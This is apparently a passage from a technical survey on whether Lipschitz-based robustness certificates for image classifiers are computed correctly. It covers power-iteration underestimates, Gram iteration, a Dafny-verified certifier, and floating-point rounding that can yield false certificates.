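At the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 limits, 2/255, Euclidean networks have nearly caught up. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers changes of 1.95/255 per value, so the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at almost 2/255 as a by-product, although it needed generated images to do so. The same conversion works for smoothing and, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, gives state-of-the-art per-pixel results. However, it fails at large limits. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing gives no useful per-pixel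 certificate once the radius exceeds the order of $1/\sqrt d$, about 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10. The LipNeXt network loses about 13 points for each additional 0.141 of Euclidean radius, so it would probably certify almost nothing at 1.74, the radius needed to cover 8/255.

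## Are the certificates correct as computed?

The case for deterministic certificates over randomized smoothing assumes that they contain no errors. The theorem behind them assumes exact real arithmetic and an $L$ that is at least the network's Lipschitz constant. In practice, a certifier estimates $L$, computes the margin with a network that rounds after every operation, and compares the two. Researchers have produced false certificates by exploiting each of these steps.

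### Norms that come out too small

Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and inflates the certified radius. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) measured this error on 100 random matrices of size $2000\times1000$. The estimate was 3.3% too low on average after 10 iterations and 0.14% too low after 100. Across ten layers, errors of 3.3% per layer would inflate the radius by about 39%, and errors of 0.14% would inflate it by 1.4%.

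The simplest remedy is to run many more rounds of power iteration for the certificate than for training. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced the CPL layer, treats 100 rounds as enough. But on some of the random matrices, power iteration needed up to 5,000 rounds to reach the exact value. Even when the estimate has stopped changing, it is not a proven bound.

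Power iteration can also settle on the wrong value. The matrix of a batch normalization layer is diagonal, so the vector can converge to a single channel and stay there even if training later makes another channel's entry larger. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a little noise to the vector in every round to prevent this.

A formula that is provably an upper bound can also give a value below the true norm when its terms are estimated by power iteration. Singla and colleagues bound the norm of a convolution by the norms of four reshaped kernels, and power iteration can underestimate those four norms. On one layer of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, Delattre and colleagues got 2.03 from this method, although the layer's norm was 2.05.

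Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a bound on the shortfall that holds with a known probability. Let $R_k$ be the estimate of the squared norm after $k$ rounds from a random Gaussian start, $n$ the number of inputs to the layer, and $\Delta_k=n(R_k-R_{k-1})$. With probability at least $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 20%, the true squared norm is at most

$$R_k+\tfrac12\left(\Delta_k+\sqrt{\Delta_k(4R_k+\Delta_k)}\right).$$

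A single run therefore gives only a weak guarantee. The largest of several such bounds is valid if any one of them is, so with 128 independent starts the probability that the largest is invalid is below $10^{-12}$.

Because of the factor $n$, the bound can stay noticeably above the estimate even when the estimate has almost stopped changing. Suppose a layer has 3,072 inputs, the squared norm is estimated at 4, and the last round raised that estimate by one millionth. The bound on the squared norm is then 4.11, so the bound on the norm is 2.03, which is 1.4% above the estimate of 2.

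### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues compute upper bounds that approach the spectral norm of $W$. They replace $W$ by $W^\top W$, do this $t$ times in total, take the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and undo the squaring with $t$ square roots. This gives an upper bound for every $t$, because the spectral norm of $W^\top W$ is the square of the spectral norm of $W$, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

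Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose spectral norm is the golden ratio, 1.61803. The Frobenius norm of $W$ is $\sqrt3$. After one step the matrix has entries 1, 1, 1 and 2, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt7$, and one square root gives 1.62658. The last column shows power iteration on the same matrix, starting from the vector $(1,0)$:

| Steps | Matrix, row by row | Gram iteration | Power iteration |
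|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1), (0, 1) | 1.73205 | 1.00000 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (1, 2) | 1.62658 | 1.58114 |
| 2 | (2, 3), (3, 5) | 1.61813 | 1.61722 |
| 3 | (13, 21), (21, 34) | 1.61803 | 1.61802 |

After three steps, Gram iteration is too high by about one part in 80 million.

In terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$, the bound after $t$ steps is

$$\left(\sigma_1^{\,p}+\sigma_2^{\,p}+\dots\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=2^{t+1}.$$

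The exponent doubles at each step, so the largest singular value soon dominates the sum. If the two largest singular values are equal, however, the error only halves at each step. On the random matrices, 10 steps gave a bound 7 parts in a million too high, and 12 steps gave one 4 parts in a trillion too high. Ten steps took 1.8 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 10 milliseconds for 100 rounds of power iteration. The entries grow so quickly that the program has to rescale the matrix at every step. It must put the scale factors back at the end, or the result is no longer a bound.

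For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues apply the method to the small matrix that a wrap-around convolution has at each frequency. With zero padding, the resulting upper bound can be too low. For one padded layer of ResNet18, the method gave 4.39, but power iteration, which never overestimates the norm, gave 4.41. Using a slightly larger wrap-around grid, as described in the section on spectral norms, avoids this error.

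### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A certificate can be wrong even when its formula is sound, because the code that computes it may have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification. They proved that if the certifier accepts an output at radius $\varepsilon$, then changing any input that produces this output by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot change its class. The proof covers the code that bounds each norm, multiplies the bounds for each pair of classes, and compares the result with the margin. It takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the two that Gram iteration relies on.

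The program computes with exact fractions. To limit their length, it truncates the entries of each matrix to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on what it removed. It computes square roots by repeated averaging, which stays above the true root.

While writing the specification, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the reference code for GloRo, the method that adds an extra "not certified" class to the network.

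- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero when power iteration rescales its vector, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length. If a layer's weights are small, the length is small too, and the addition makes the estimated norm too low. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the estimate was 6% too low.
- **Ties.** The code compares the winning logit with its rivals, and it excluded every logit equal to the highest one instead of only the winner. If all the logits were equal, no rival was left and the code certified the output at any radius, though the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows the weights can find such inputs for real image classifiers.
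- **Rounding.** With weights near the smallest numbers that the 32-bit format handles normally, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified everything.

The first fault is serious because scale can move from one layer of a ReLU network to another without changing the network's function. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinarily trained digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and moved scale between its layers until one layer's weights were tiny. The GloRo code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for a network trained with GloRo. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images that the code had certified, so the network can have been robust on at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images.

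The faulty code was nearly right on networks that nobody had tampered with. Tobler and colleagues trained three fully connected ReLU networks with GloRo. The verified certifier gave certified accuracies of 95.40% on digits, 79.54% on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 35.95% on CIFAR-10, which are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 points below the unverified figures. Some of that difference may come from looseness in the verified bounds, so the share of false certificates could be even smaller.

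Computing with exact fractions is slow. The norms took 17 minutes for digits and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 3,072 inputs. They are computed once per network, and certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding in the network itself

The proof in Dafny assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Rounding can change an output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no useful Lipschitz constant, even when the same network computed with real numbers does.

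The slack in the product bound does not always absorb these errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the certifier and the three networks from the earlier paper, which Murray co-wrote. A search near the decision boundary found false certificates on every network, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. The radii shrink as numerical precision increases, from between 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit numbers to around $10^{-15}$ with 64-bit numbers.

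Murray then looked for false certificates that a user would care about, at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and between two ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values. The search found none on the naturally trained networks. To overturn a certificate, the rounding errors at the two images together must exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the slack in the Lipschitz bound, and in these networks the errors are far too small.

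An adversary who controls the weights can make them large. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers that a network adds up, and the size of the intermediate values is something that a certificate based on layer norms does not take into account. Murray altered the three networks so that they computed almost the same function on paper but with rounding errors about a million times larger. Their accuracy fell by less than two points, and the certifier's view of them hardly changed. The search then refuted these certificates at the standard radii:

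| Network | Refuted test images | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss perturbations, so these counts are lower bounds. Increasing the Lipschitz constant would not fix the problem, because the errors do not shrink as the inputs get closer together.

### A separate bound on rounding error

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the network on paper and adds a bound on how far the executed network can stray from it. Let $L$ be the constant for the gap between the winning logit and a rival. The argument has three steps:

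1. At any perturbed input, the computed margin is at least the true margin minus $E_{\text{ball}}$, a bound on rounding error that holds throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$.
2. The true margin there is at least the true margin at the original input minus $L\varepsilon$.
3. The true margin at the original input is at least the computed one minus $E_{\text{centre}}$, a bound on the rounding error at that input.

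So the prediction is safe if, for every rival,

$$\text{computed margin}-L\varepsilon-E_{\text{centre}}-E_{\text{ball}}>0.$$

The certifier computes the two error bounds in a pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error. The new error grows with the length of the layer's input, the number of terms in each sum and the norm of the matrix of absolute weights, which can be many times the spectral norm. At each layer the certifier also checks that no number can overflow.

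For CIFAR-10, the first layer sums 3,072 products, each with a relative rounding error of at most $2^{-24}$. The images have an average Euclidean norm of about 29, so the worst-case error is around 0.005 times the norm of the matrix of absolute weights. That is noticeable compared with a radius of 0.141, and the seven hidden layers that follow add more error.

These are worst cases, and measurement can tighten them. Before deployment, one can run the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well and measure how far the 32-bit activations differ from it. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for six fully connected networks trained with GloRo. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 features, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes:

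| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The loss from bounding the rounding error is at most three or four points, except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while the allowance for perturbations grows with the certified radius. The average input is 207 times as long as the radius on CIFAR-10 and only 35 times as long on 62-class EMNIST. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

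The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the standard radii.

Murray runs the matrix products of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on their rounding error. This is much faster than using exact fractions. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 takes 19.5 seconds, and the results agree with the exact-fraction bounds to within about 4 parts in 100 billion. Certifying an image takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

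Murray also ran ERAN, the only other public verifier for networks of this size that accounts for rounding. ERAN tracks the rounding error of individual products through the network, and its allowances for this error compound. On CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy fell from 41.26% when rounding was ignored to 3.00% when it was included, even though ERAN certified a smaller set of perturbations and Murray had adjusted the accounting in its favour.

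### What this means for the published figures

The certified accuracies in the previous section all assume that the network computes in real arithmetic. The figures for Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo, CPL and LiResNet also depend on power iteration. AOL and SLL layers need no iteration, so only rounding can affect their certificates. Orthogonal layers need no norm estimate either, but the computed matrices must be orthogonal to within a small error.

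For ordinary 32-bit networks, the published figures are probably close to correct. Tobler and colleagues found differences of at most 0.22 points, and Murray found no false certificates at the standard radii on naturally trained networks. But both results come from small fully connected networks, and the published records are for much larger convolutional and residual ones. A proof that includes rounding would lower the figures by more than the actual errors do. The reduction could be large on ImageNet, because a mid-grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 194, nearly 1,400 times the radius of 0.141.

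Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, the largest of these networks, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Brau and colleagues observe that with reduced precision, whether a certificate is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Murray's analysis is useful only if the number of terms in each sum, times the relative rounding error, is well below 1. For the widest LipNeXt network, with 5,792 channels, this product is about 23 in bfloat16 and 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic. The analysis might therefore prove a certificate from a 32-bit run correct, but bfloat16 is far outside its useful range. Real rounding errors partly cancel and are much smaller than the worst case. Many accelerators also add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which Murray leaves to future work. For now, the certifier accepts nothing at 16 bits, even on the small networks.

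Both certifiers handle only fully connected ReLU networks, and the Dafny one also requires layers without offsets. Murray's theory is more general and probably extends to zero-padded convolutions, but not yet to residual connections or to activations whose computation involves rounding.

Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but users also have to trust the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python written with the help of generative AI. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the verified Dafny program on the three image networks.

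The proof also assumes that the hardware and software follow the standard rules for rounding. TensorFlow, a common deep learning library, departs from them in 32-bit arithmetic by replacing extremely small numbers with zero. Murray worked out by hand how to enlarge the error bounds for this case but has not yet checked that extension in Rocq.
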